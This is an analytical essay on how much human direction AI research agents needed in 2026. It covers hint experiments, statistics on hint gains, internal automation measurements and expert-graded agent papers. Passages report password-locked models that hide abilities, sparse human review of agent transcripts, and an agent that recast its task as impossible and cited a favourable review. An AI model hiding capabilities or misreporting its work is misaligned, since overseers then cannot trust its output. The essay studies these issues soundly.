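OpenAI also attempted First Proof, but its result is hard to compare with Aletheia's because people helped the model. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten problems. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that OpenAI considered at least five of the proofs likely to be correct, and that human supervision was limited but researchers sometimes prompted the model. According to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*, this prompting broke the challenge's rules.

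Anthropic (2026), a competitor of OpenAI, quotes a prompt for Problem 6, which concerns the mathematics of networks. The prompt began, "Try using a BSS barrier type argument," and then identified which parts would need hard thought. Anthropic argues that this narrowed the search considerably, and it probably did, since the prompt included a proof technique. But the hint's value depends on the agent. Aletheia found no solution to Problem 6 in two runs, whereas researchers at the software company Cursor presented one that their system had generated autonomously.

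A reader can interpret a result like this only if the report answers five questions:

- Who helped? The author of the gold solution, a specialist in the field and a general programmer can offer very different help, even in the same number of minutes.
- When did they help? People can write hints before a run, answer questions or interrupt during it, and correct the result afterwards. In the Erdős study, they corrected minor inaccuracies in some of the solutions.
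- What did they know of the solution? Someone who has seen it can guide the agent merely by choosing which mistake to mention. The technique in the Problem 6 prompt is named after Batson, Spielman and Srivastava, and the last two helped to write the First Proof problems, so a mathematician could have guessed it without knowing the solution. The prompt alone doesn't show whether that happened.
- What did they supply? The report should include the exact text, in order, and distinguish missing specification from hints.
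- Which runs did they discard? The report should give the total number of attempts, the number of problems tried and the method for selecting the published result.

*AI Usage Cards* (2023) proposed an early standard form for disclosing where AI helped a human researcher, with separate blocks for project stages such as developing ideas, running experiments and writing. When an agent does most of the work, readers need to know where a human helped the agent.

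Feng, Trinh and colleagues designed "human-AI interaction cards", which list the main human inputs and AI outputs in order. The card for a paper on eigenweights, a set of constants from arithmetic geometry, shows that a person asked the AI system Aletheia three questions about three families of mathematical groups, and that it answered each one correctly. The card for a paper about arrangements of points in networks shows that Aletheia outlined a proof with the crucial ideas, and that people then worked out the details and found simpler proofs for some parts.

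Feng, Trinh and colleagues combine the cards with a letter for autonomy and a number for mathematical significance. H means that the content is primarily human, C that people and AI both made essential contributions, and A that the AI generated the core content without essential human intervention. The numbers run from 0 for negligible novelty, through 2 for publishable research, to 4 for a landmark breakthrough. The eigenweights paper is A2, and the paper on networks is C2. They suggest that authors publish at least the most important prompts and outputs in full for any result rated C or A.

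A card records what people supplied much better than what they discarded. For the paper on networks, several other models received the same difficult question, and the human authors found only Aletheia's answer useful. This appears in a footnote but not on the card. The card also credits Gemini 3 Deep Think with solving the paper's first problem, while the main text credits Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The eigenweights card begins with the first of Aletheia's three successes. It omits that the project grew from a special case with a known answer, that every model failed this case at first, and that the team posed the general question only after a later model had solved the special case.

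## What a gain from hints shows about an agent's ability

A hint gain depends on both the agent and the hint, but people usually want to know about the agent alone. They draw three kinds of conclusion from it. If an agent succeeds with a hint, they conclude that the task is solvable. They infer which skill the agent lacks from the kind of hint that helps. They also predict that a later model will be able to do the same tasks without hints.

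Each conclusion depends on assumptions that average success rates can't establish. RExBench is useful for testing these assumptions because Edwards and colleagues published the results for every agent, task and level of help.

### Solvability

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- A run that passes the evaluation has done what the instruction asked.
- The hint contains only information that the agent could have derived from its inputs.
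- So a capable enough agent could complete the task from the instruction and files alone.

The first premise looks safe in RExBench, because Edwards and colleagues saw no incorrect program produce results inside the accepted range and no correct one produce results outside it. To support the second premise, they revised the instructions until the gold solution needed nothing from outside the supplied inputs, and they added any model identifier or necessary hyperparameter missing from the README and the paper. But the people who judged the inputs sufficient already knew the solution, so they could have overlooked a gap that only a newcomer would notice.

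This argument is unnecessary for most of the tasks. Agents solved ten of the 12 tasks with some help, and for nine of those ten, at least one agent also succeeded without hints. The exception is CheckEval, which requires a statistical model that learns how much weight to give each question on a grading checklist. All 70 CheckEval runs without hints failed, across both scaffolds and all seven models, while eight of the 140 runs with hints succeeded.

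CheckEval may just be hard. Its gold solution raises the code's cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths a program can take, by 93, and the next highest increase is 29. But the results can't rule out that the hints filled a gap in the instruction. An engineer who had never seen the gold solution could settle this by attempting the task without hints.

We learn much less from failure with hints, because an agent can fail a sound task. No agent solved the "Reasoning or Reciting" task or the "VariErr-NLI" task. With hints, OpenHands with Claude 4.5 Opus, Claude 4 Sonnet or GPT-5 produced a program that ran to the end in 28 of 30 attempts at "Reasoning or Reciting", but all 28 gave wrong numbers. On "VariErr-NLI", only four of the 30 programs ran to the end. When programs run but always give wrong numbers, the task may contain a subtle difficulty or the instruction may omit a requirement,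 and someone would have to read the code to find out which.

### Diagnosis

RExBench's localization hints helped more than its step-by-step hints, so it is tempting to conclude that the agents were bad at finding their way around a project. That conclusion assumes that:

- the hint supplied one kind of information and changed nothing else;
- the agent had failed because it couldn't get that information;
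- getting it takes one particular skill, in this case searching code.

The results on the Entity Tracking task contradict this reading. The task extends a study of how well language models track things described in a text, and the agent has to run the experiment on a model that also handles images. The table shows the results for OpenHands with Claude 4.5 Opus.

| Help | Gold solution's files edited | Program ran to the end | Correct result |
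|---|---|---|---|
| No hints | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Localization hints | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Localization and step-by-step hints | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The agent edited every expected file in all 15 runs, so it didn't need help finding them. Without hints its programs crashed, and with both kinds of hints they ran but computed the wrong thing. Some localization hints in RExBench give a fact instead of a location, so the hint for this task may have supplied a setting that prevented the crash. The paper doesn't identify which part of the hint helped.

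Claude 4.5 Opus was able to solve Entity Tracking without hints, and did so in all five runs with aider, a much simpler scaffold. The problem arose only in OpenHands, where other strong models (Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5) also crashed in every run without hints. The weaker o4-mini, however, produced a working program in every such run and the right answer in two.

This one task has a surprisingly large effect on the averages. The next table counts successful runs for all seven OpenHands agents together.

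| Tasks | No hints | Localization hints | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity Tracking | 2 of 35 | 25 of 35 | 8 of 35 |
| The other 11 tasks | 80 of 385 (21%) | 102 of 385 (26%) | 111 of 385 (29%) |
| All 12 tasks | 82 of 420 (20%) | 127 of 420 (30%) | 119 of 420 (28%) |

Localization hints brought 45 more successes, 23 of them on Entity Tracking. All of o1's gain came from Entity Tracking, since it solved nothing else with those hints. This weakens o1 as a counterexample to the claim that agents need a base level of competence to use hints, because o1 had seemed to benefit broadly despite starting at 0%.

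Entity Tracking also explains why step-by-step hints looked harmful on average. With them, models had 17 fewer successes on this task and nine more on the other tasks combined. Claude 4.5 Opus, o1 and o4-mini fell to zero successes with these more detailed hints, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet still succeeded every time. As with the helper function in the Othello task, the hint was usable, but it apparently led some models to try a version that they got wrong.

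The WinoDict results seem to support the diagnosis better, but they differ between models. With localization hints, Claude 4.5 Opus's file recall rose from 25% to 75% and its success rate from 40% to 80%. Claude 4 Sonnet's file recall rose almost as much, from 25% to 65%, but its success rate fell from 60% to 20%. File recall is also a rough measure, since an agent can put correct code in new files. OpenHands with Claude 4.5 Opus solved COGS in every unaided run while editing only half of the expected files.

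A hint might help without supplying any missing information. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models that researchers trained to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, which gave no information about the task. The researchers acknowledge that ordinary failures may work differently, but a hint could act partly like a password by prompting a model to use something it already knew.

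To identify which skill an agent lacks, an experimenter would need to split each hint into single facts, test them separately, and add a control hint of similar length that directs the agent's attention without giving the answer. Even then, the result would depend on what else the agent knew, as the oracle experiments showed for edit locations.

### How uncertain the 20-point gain is

Localization hints raised the average success rate of OpenHands with Claude 4.5 Opus from 42% to 62%. The changes by task, in percentage points, were:

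- +100 for Entity Tracking
- +60 for Mission Impossible
- +40 for CheckEval, Explain then Translate and WinoDict
- +20 for Re-reading
- 0 for Tree of Thoughts, Reasoning or Reciting and VariErr-NLI
- −20 for COGS, Instruction Tuning and Othello

These add up to 240 points, or an average of 20. Their standard deviation, *s*, is 37.2 points, so the standard error of the average is

*s*/√*n* = 37.2/√12 = 10.7 points

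For 12 tasks, a 95% interval extends 2.2 standard errors on each side of the estimate (from the *t* distribution with 11 degrees of freedom). The 20-point gain therefore has an interval from about −4 to 44 points, which includes zero.

Without Entity Tracking, the average gain is 12.7 points, with an interval from −6 to 32. Dropping the task with the largest gain always lowers the average, so this isn't a corrected estimate. Dropping one of the three tasks that got worse would raise the average to 23.6. The conflicting figures for Instruction Tuning matter less. If the agent never solved that task, with or without localization hints, the average gain becomes 22 points, with an interval from −1 to 44.

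The interval treats the 12 tasks as a random sample of research extensions, but Edwards and colleagues chose papers partly to match their own expertise and partly because the released code worked, and every gold solution had to run in under 12 hours. The interval therefore reflects only the chance variation in drawing 12 tasks from a pool of similar ones. The difference between that pool and research in general could be larger than this variation.

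The calculation also assumes that averages over 12 tasks follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, which is doubtful when one task changed by 100 points. The usual justification is the central limit theorem, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against relying on with fewer than a few hundred data points. A sign-flip test doesn't need this assumption. If the hints made no difference, each task's change was equally likely to be a rise or a fall of the same size. Nine tasks changed, which gives 512 combinations of rises and falls, and 62 of them (12%) produce an average change of at least 20 points in either direction. The evidence for a general benefit is therefore suggestive but not strong.

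If we treat the 12 tasks as fixed and count only the agent's run-to-run variation, the standard error of the gain is about 6 points and the interval runs from about 7 to 33 points. The hints therefore very probably helped this agent on these tasks, though they might not help it as much on other tasks.

The same distinction applies to single success rates. The error bars in Edwards and colleagues' main results come from the variation across all runs. If the 60 runs were independent, the standard error of the 42% success rate would be about 6 points. But runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the standard error calculated across tasks is about 12 points. More runs of the same tasks would do little to reduce that error. To estimate the hint gain to within 10 points, an evaluator would need about 55 tasks that vary as much as these.

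### Forecast

The forecast is based on the idea that a hint has the same effect as a small advance in ability. On this view, an agent that succeeds with a little help can nearly succeed alone, so the next model or two should succeed without help. This reasoning holds only if the hint and the later model remove the same obstacles.

On RExBench, OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet reached 43% with localization hints, and the later Claude 4.5 Opus reached 42% without any. These overall scores fit the forecast very well, but the two models succeeded on different tasks. The table leaves out three tasks on which all three success rates were zero.

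| Task | Claude 4 Sonnet, no hints | Claude 4 Sonnet, localization hints | Claude 4.5 Opus, no hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| COGS | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Entity Tracking | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Explain then Translate | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| Instruction Tuning | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Mission Impossible | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Othello | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Re-reading | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Tree of Thoughts | 40% | 40% | 100% |
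| WinoDict | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Average of all 12 | 33% | 43% | 42% |

Hints helped Claude 4 Sonnet most on Entity Tracking and Mission Impossible, but the newer Claude 4.5 Opus still failed nearly all its runs without hints on both tasks. Opus improved most over Sonnet on Tree of Thoughts, where hints hadn't helped Sonnet at all.

Claude 4 Sonnet's unaided results would have predicted which tasks Claude 4.5 Opus could solve more accurately than its results with hints. Its unaided results differ from Claude 4.5 Opus's unaided results by an average of 12 points per task, while its results with hints differ by 28. Chance alone would produce a difference of roughly 9 points between two sets of five runs by the same agent. The pattern is similar for GPT-5 (15 points without hints, 22 with them) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (22 and 28).

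The forecast was more accurate with aider. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 20% with localization hints, and Claude 4.5 Opus reached 23% without them. On individual tasks, Sonnet's results with hints differed from Opus's unaided results by an average of 13 points, while Sonnet's unaided results differed by 10. But most aider agents failed most tasks in every condition, so there was little room for large differences.

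Even the agreement between the averages may be luck. The difference between 43% and 42% has a 95% interval from about −24 to 27 points if the tasks are treated as a sample. The forecast is also hard to prove wrong because it has no date. If models keep improving, some later model will match almost any assisted rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 40% with localization hints. Its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet, reached only 33% without them, and Claude 4.5 Opus then reached 42%.

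Re-reading is the one modest success among individual tasks. Before Claude 4.5 Opus, only OpenHands with o4-mini had solved it, in two runs with localization hints. Claude 4.5 Opus then solved it without hints in one of five runs.

### Evidence from capability elicitation

Capability elicitation means finding the prompts, tools, scaffold or small amount of training that a model needs to do what it is already capable of. Research on elicitation provides a larger test of the forecast because researchers have compared basic and optimized setups across several generations of models.

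In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold that offered two command shells and a file editor. The model solved about 33% of the tasks, compared with 62.2% for the same model in the best public scaffold. The leading scaffolds often used more computation and knowledge of the benchmark, for example through separate prompts for isolating a bug, writing tests and trying again. Such prompts resemble general hints because they give the model an approach to a type of task without revealing the answer to any particular task.

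Pimpale and colleagues then forecast the scores for January 2026. They expected 54% from the trend with their simple scaffold and 87% with the best scaffolds. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, reports a test of current models, all with the same minimal scaffold and system prompt. Claude 4.5 Opus came first with 76.8%, and all the top ten solved at least 70%.

Later models with a basic scaffold surpassed the 62.2% that an earlier model had reached only with an optimized one. They also beat the forecast from basic-scaffold results by more than 20 points. In this case, the optimized result predicted later basic-scaffold performance better than the trend in basic-scaffold results did, though it was still too low.

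The support is limited because the top Claude 4.5 Opus result used a high reasoning setting, and Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method ignored gains from extra computation during a run. Contamination of SWE-bench Verified may also have raised the later models' scores. Neither problem would explain why one model's optimized result should predict another model's score on a particular task.

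Guidance that helps an earlier model can lower a later model's score. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) compares simple requests for step-by-step reasoning with a more restrictive prompt called Sculpting. On 100 problems, Sculpting raised GPT-4o's score from 93% to 97%, but GPT-5 scored 99% with the simple request and 97% with Sculpting. On 1,317 problems, GPT-5 scored 96.4% with the simple request and 94.0% with Sculpting.

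These results fit the forecast in one respect, since GPT-5 with no special prompt scored 97% on the 100 problems, the same as GPT-4o with its best prompt. But Sculpting, which added four points to GPT-4o's score, lowered GPT-5's. An assisted rate may roughly predict the overall level a later model will reach, but it is a poor guide to which tasks that model will solve or how much the same help will improve its score.

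### Hints written in hindsight

RExBench's hint writers could draw on a finished solution, so they knew which fact in a long README mattered and which reasonable worries the agent could ignore. A hint that points to one fact therefore also implies that the others probably matter less. A colleague advising on an unsolved problem doesn't have this knowledge.

Hindsight helps when checking whether a task is solvable, because it makes the hint more likely to be correct. It is more of a problem for diagnosis, because the writer's idea of the hard part comes from one route to the answer, and an agent taking another route may get stuck somewhere else. A hint based on the solution also doesn't always help more than a simpler one. On CheckEval, Claude 4.5 Opus solved two of five runs with localization hints and none after the step-by-step hints were added.

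An experimenter could measure the effect of hindsight by having one expert write hints before solving a task and another write them afterwards. RExBench doesn't include this comparison. But useful help doesn't always require hindsight. In a study by Li and colleagues, a stronger model wrote reproduction tests without seeing the solution, and those tests helped a weaker model considerably.

### Denied tools

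Some of the gain from hints may only make up for RExBench's agents not being able to run Python. On Entity Tracking, running the code would have revealed the crash. If that had let Claude 4.5 Opus solve the task every time, its success rate without hints would have been 50% instead of 42%, and the gain from hints would have been 12 points.

Access to Python might not have been enough. The gold solution for Entity Tracking takes two hours on an A100, a powerful graphics processor, and a small test machine might not have been able to load the model. The objection doesn't invalidate the 20-point gain for the agent as tested, but it means the figure may not apply to agents with ordinary tools, which most developers use.

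### Floors and ceilings

Claude 4.5 Opus in OpenHands solved three of the 12 tasks (COGS, Othello and Tree of Thoughts) in every unaided run, so hints could not raise its scores on them. No agent ever succeeded on two others, Reasoning or Reciting and VariErr-NLI, so there is no evidence that a gain was possible on those. On the remaining seven tasks, localization hints raised Claude's success rate from 29% to 69%.

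The true effect may still not be 40 points, because choosing tasks by their unaided scores favours those where the agent had bad luck without hints, and scores on those tasks would tend to improve in a second set of runs anyway. Five runs also leave a lot of doubt about whether a task is at the floor, since an agent with a 45% chance of success would fail all five about 5% of the time. An evaluator can avoid the selection bias by using a separate set of trial runs to choose tasks of medium difficulty, then running the hint experiment afresh. Normalized gain doesn't solve the problem, because it doesn't show which tasks were stuck at zero or 100%.

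### More attempts and better scaffolds

Perhaps the agent could have reached the same success rate without hints by trying again. For each task with *c* successes in five runs, the chance that *k* of those runs include at least one success is

1 − C(5 − *c*, *k*)/C(5, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. The averages over the 12 tasks for OpenHands with Claude 4.5 Opus are:

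| Unaided attempts | At least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 42% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 5 | 67% |

Four unaided attempts therefore match one attempt with localization hints, at 62%, or five if the Instruction Tuning successes are errors. The earlier estimate from the average success rate was two. Without hints, more attempts didn't solve CheckEval or Entity Tracking, but with hints the agent solved each at least once. Someone would also have to recognise the correct result among the repeated attempts.

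A model that repeatedly fails a task in one scaffold can sometimes solve it in another. Claude 4.5 Opus failed Entity Tracking five times in OpenHands and solved it five times in aider, although aider was worse overall. The 100-point gain from hints on Entity Tracking therefore measured help that the model could also get from a different scaffold. Across all the tasks, though, one unaided run in each scaffold would have produced at least one success on about 53% of them, the same as two runs in OpenHands.

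However, a better scaffold may also bring in outside help. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) describes experiments in which stronger models wrote scaffolds for weaker ones. In the 72 runs analyzed, many scaffolds sent questions from different benchmarks to different procedures or forced the weaker model to reason step by step. Fewer used elaborate methods such as voting among several answers, and the paper attributes effective scaffolding mainly to "disciplined task engineering". A model that improves with such a scaffold already had some of the necessary ability, but it is also using knowledge of the tasks that the stronger model built into the scaffold.

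## How much human direction research agents needed in 2026

RExBench tests agents only on implementing research, because people chose the question and designed the experiment before the agent started. A complete project also includes choosing a question, designing a study that could answer it, judging what the results show and writing them up. An agent may need no help with one part and fail completely at another, so it matters which parts a claim about "automated research" covers.

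The parts don't always happen in order, because a researcher who finds a result unconvincing goes back to the design or gives up the question. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides research more finely, listing more than sixty tasks that AI companies do in six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. (O\*NET is a database of the tasks in American jobs.) Building and running both count as implementation here. OpenAI and Anthropic each used part of Epoch AI's work in September 2026, when they published measurements of how their own researchers use agents.

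### OpenAI's record of interventions

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A well-defined task already has a research question and usually much of the study design. The definition sets no limit on the amount of direction, so an agent that needs a correction every hour could qualify if it finishes the task.

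OpenAI used an AI classifier to measure how often coding agents succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably take and left out any whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But over the last six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

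More than half of the agents' successes on these tasks involved an intervention, so the agents finished fewer than half of the tasks alone, even if they eventually succeeded on all of them. If they succeeded on 70%, they finished fewer than 35% alone.

Nobody reran the tasks without the human input, so that figure isn't an unaided success rate. In OpenAI's count, as in any intervention count, a one-word correction counts the same as a new experimental design.

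Users' habits also affect the count. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers general use of its agents, found that experienced users of Claude Code more often let the agent act without approving each step, but also interrupted it. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that it came partly from people giving existing models more freedom.

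Researchers often summarize an agent's results as a time horizon, the length of task at which the agent succeeds in a stated share of attempts. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would take. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks that take a person 15 minutes, and less often on longer ones, has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding that most successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved an intervention. METR's figure is for a 50% success rate, and the figure for 80% would be lower if success falls with task length. METR also uses fixed benchmark tasks, and Epoch AI points out that these leave out much of what makes research difficult, such as coordinating five projects at once without a clear criterion for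 success. Researchers at OpenAI can also intervene before a run fails, and then nobody learns whether the agent would have recovered.

OpenAI also sorted the text its agents produced into Epoch AI's phases. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, agents were producing more text in every phase, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring experiments, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. According to OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The text counts are consistent with this but don't prove it. Even if agents did most of the planning, it would be a small fraction of the text, because choosing between two experiments may take one sentence and implementing the chosen one may take thousands of lines.

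Implementation has changed the most. Attendance fell at help sessions that several OpenAI teams held for researchers, and one team stopped its sessions to work on other improvements. Posts in a main technical support channel also declined. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek notes in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. It includes time agents spend on approaches that fail.

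### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic measured who leads the work instead of counting interventions. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale that Epoch AI had proposed in June.

| Level | Name | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | People do everything |
| 1 | Marginal | AI occasionally helps with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
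| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large parts under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together |
| 4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the task with little or no human involvement |

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and no measured area had reached level 5. About two thirds was therefore at level 3, where a person still makes the decisions.

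At level 4, the agent "leads" a task, but somebody else has requested it and can correct the agent along the way. A researcher could interrupt a task three times, and it could still count as one that Claude led. Anthropic's 26% therefore doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding that most of the longer successful tasks included an intervention.

Agents can also work with little human supervision. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automated system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those went to people. That system looks for unsafe behaviour. Researchers presumably check their own agents' results separately, but people can't be reading most of what 30,000 agents do.

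The index is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models of internal work records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method. A model rating these records might miss a decision people made in conversation and credit Claude with an idea it was given. It might also miss work an agent did without leaving a message.

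If Anthropic rated both months in the same way, a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to dismiss as noise in the ratings. The share may have risen because agents took the lead on tasks where they used to collaborate, or because researchers started more of the kinds of tasks that agents already led. Only the first explanation means that a given task needed less direction.

No outside organization seems to have checked the ratings. METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic self-assessment that relied on a staff survey about how useful the models were. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR cited problems with the survey's interpretation, sample size and question framing, as well as the difficulty of getting calibrated answers in such surveys. It concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The index depends on a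 model's judgment rather than on a staff survey. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor key metrics.

Anthropic has also tried to measure models' judgment directly, according to gentic.news's summary of the company's June report. Models proposed the next step at a point in a research session, and their proposals were compared with the human researcher's choice. The best model's step was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This suggests that models now make good local design decisions. But a person had steered each session up to that point, so the test shows little about whether a model would notice, three days into a project, that the whole approach was a dead end. Anthropic's report still listed that ability, along with choosing which problems matter, among people's advantages.

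### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on almost everything in a research project after the choice of question. They took two research questions from papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so an agent couldn't remember the answers or look them up. The agent had to write its own paper, and researchers who had written the original then graded it as conference reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

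The first question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personas (its stable patterns of behaviour) as positions in a "trait space" by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The second was about TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data and can lose accuracy unnoticed when new data differ from the examples they were given. The task was to design a detector that raises an alarm when accuracy falls, but not when the data change harmlessly.

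The original authors wrote the questions, and Kirgis and colleagues say the questions didn't hint at promising paths. The agents still received a good deal of background. The TabPFN text explained why existing detectors fall short and listed four properties of these models that a good detector should use, including their speed and the set of examples they are given before each prediction. A capable agent could have found these properties in published papers, so the list is a mild hint under the derivability test.

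Both main runs used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate computing budget. It could also get reviews of its drafts from another copy of the model and three outside AI reviewing tools.

The agents did all the engineering, though people had to fix one bug in OpenClaw. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments, collected reviews by web and email, and produced finished documents. Of the 11 collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand, 9 expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

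Kirgis and colleagues intervened twice more. They gave the agents 24 more hours after the agents submitted drafts that their own AI reviewer had rated below acceptance. Later, they asked the agents to rewrite the papers because the prose was very hard to understand. They did not tell the agents what to study or how to study it either time.

The original authors rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
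|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |

The reviewers objected mostly to the studies' design and conclusions. The personas agent had picked its traits by hand and trained on little data, without justifying either choice. The reviewer, David Africa, thought the results came from decisions made after the fact. The TabPFN agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent also proposed a detector that uses only the model's predictions. It beat two existing detectors on artificial changes to the data, but the paper didn't compare them on real changes, where the new detector's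 score fell from 0.76 to 0.60 (guessing gives 0.5).

Both reviewers found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but the agents tested these ideas too weakly and dropped them too soon. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours, and then reframed the project as proof that what it had been asked to build was impossible.

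The agents found it even harder to judge their work. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it found many of the faults that the human experts later found. But it listed these faults among many minor complaints, and the agents gave them all about the same weight. They added caveats and narrowed their claims when the work needed a new design instead. An outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. Neither agent started over, although each finished with more than half of its model budget left.

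The write-up failed for simpler reasons. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have been enough to get them rejected without review. The personas paper had no figures in its main text, while the original authors' paper had 15.

To check whether OpenClaw was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent found and used a real dataset, a clear improvement. But it used up its budget in just over two days, spending most of it on testing hypotheses and leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing. It too made no novel contribution. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Claude Fable 5 as a researcher because Anthropic had limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research.

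Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers in mind. The agents had to hand in a paper, so they couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement by AI is near. They published the reviews so that others could check their interpretation, and judging the faults described above doesn't depend much on taste.

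The experiment shows that general advice, more time and a request for clearer writing weren't enough. It doesn't show how much direction the agents needed, because nobody tested what would happen if a researcher gave specific instructions during the project. One sentence on the second day, such as "test this on real data before you give up on it", might have rescued the TabPFN project, or the agent might have needed a new instruction every few hours.

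Some AI-written papers have done better with reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues cite AI Scientist-v2, a system that produced three papers for a 2025 workshop, one of which scored above the acceptance threshold. Another system, Zochi, had a paper accepted at a major conference, though people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers. These results are weaker evidence than they appear, because a developer can submit many papers and publicize only the successes. Reviewers also often disagree. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they reached different decisions on about a quarter of them.

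The experts in the shadow evaluations could see what was wrong because they had spent months on the same questions. However, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that many tasks in AI safety research are hard to supervise, so agents could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents detect. On such tasks, people might stop directing agents because the work looks finished, even if it still contains errors.

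### Research with a fixed score

Agents did much better when people had decided in advance how to judge the result. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents look for ways to train unwanted behaviour out of small language models. The ten behaviours included deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that failed both shadow evaluations.

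For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of the literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper and trained the small model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agent tried again.

The score on each benchmark was the normalized gain over the untrained model. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these gains, which is zero if any gain is zero, so they had to improve on every benchmark. For example, a method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero. The program also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

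For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours proposing a method. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of work.

Chen and colleagues say this isn't a direct comparison, for two reasons. The researchers had one attempt and never saw a result, while the agents could learn from each score. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. If all 150 methods were equally good, the best measured score would be about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise above their true quality, or nearly 8 points if the standard deviation were 3 points. The best human idea for each behaviour came from only about four, each averaged over three training runs, so luck inflated its score much less.

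Luck doesn't explain the whole result, because the top method for each of the ten behaviours also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues conclude that people should choose or build the benchmarks, let agents search for promising methods, and then refine what the agents find.

They also ran a controlled test of human direction, which is rarer. In 30 runs, the agents started from one of the human ideas. They had to implement it faithfully and try to improve it, and could then bring in other ideas or abandon it if something else clearly worked better. In 30 other runs on the same seven behaviours, the agents chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well. Giving each of five agents working together a different human idea didn't help either.

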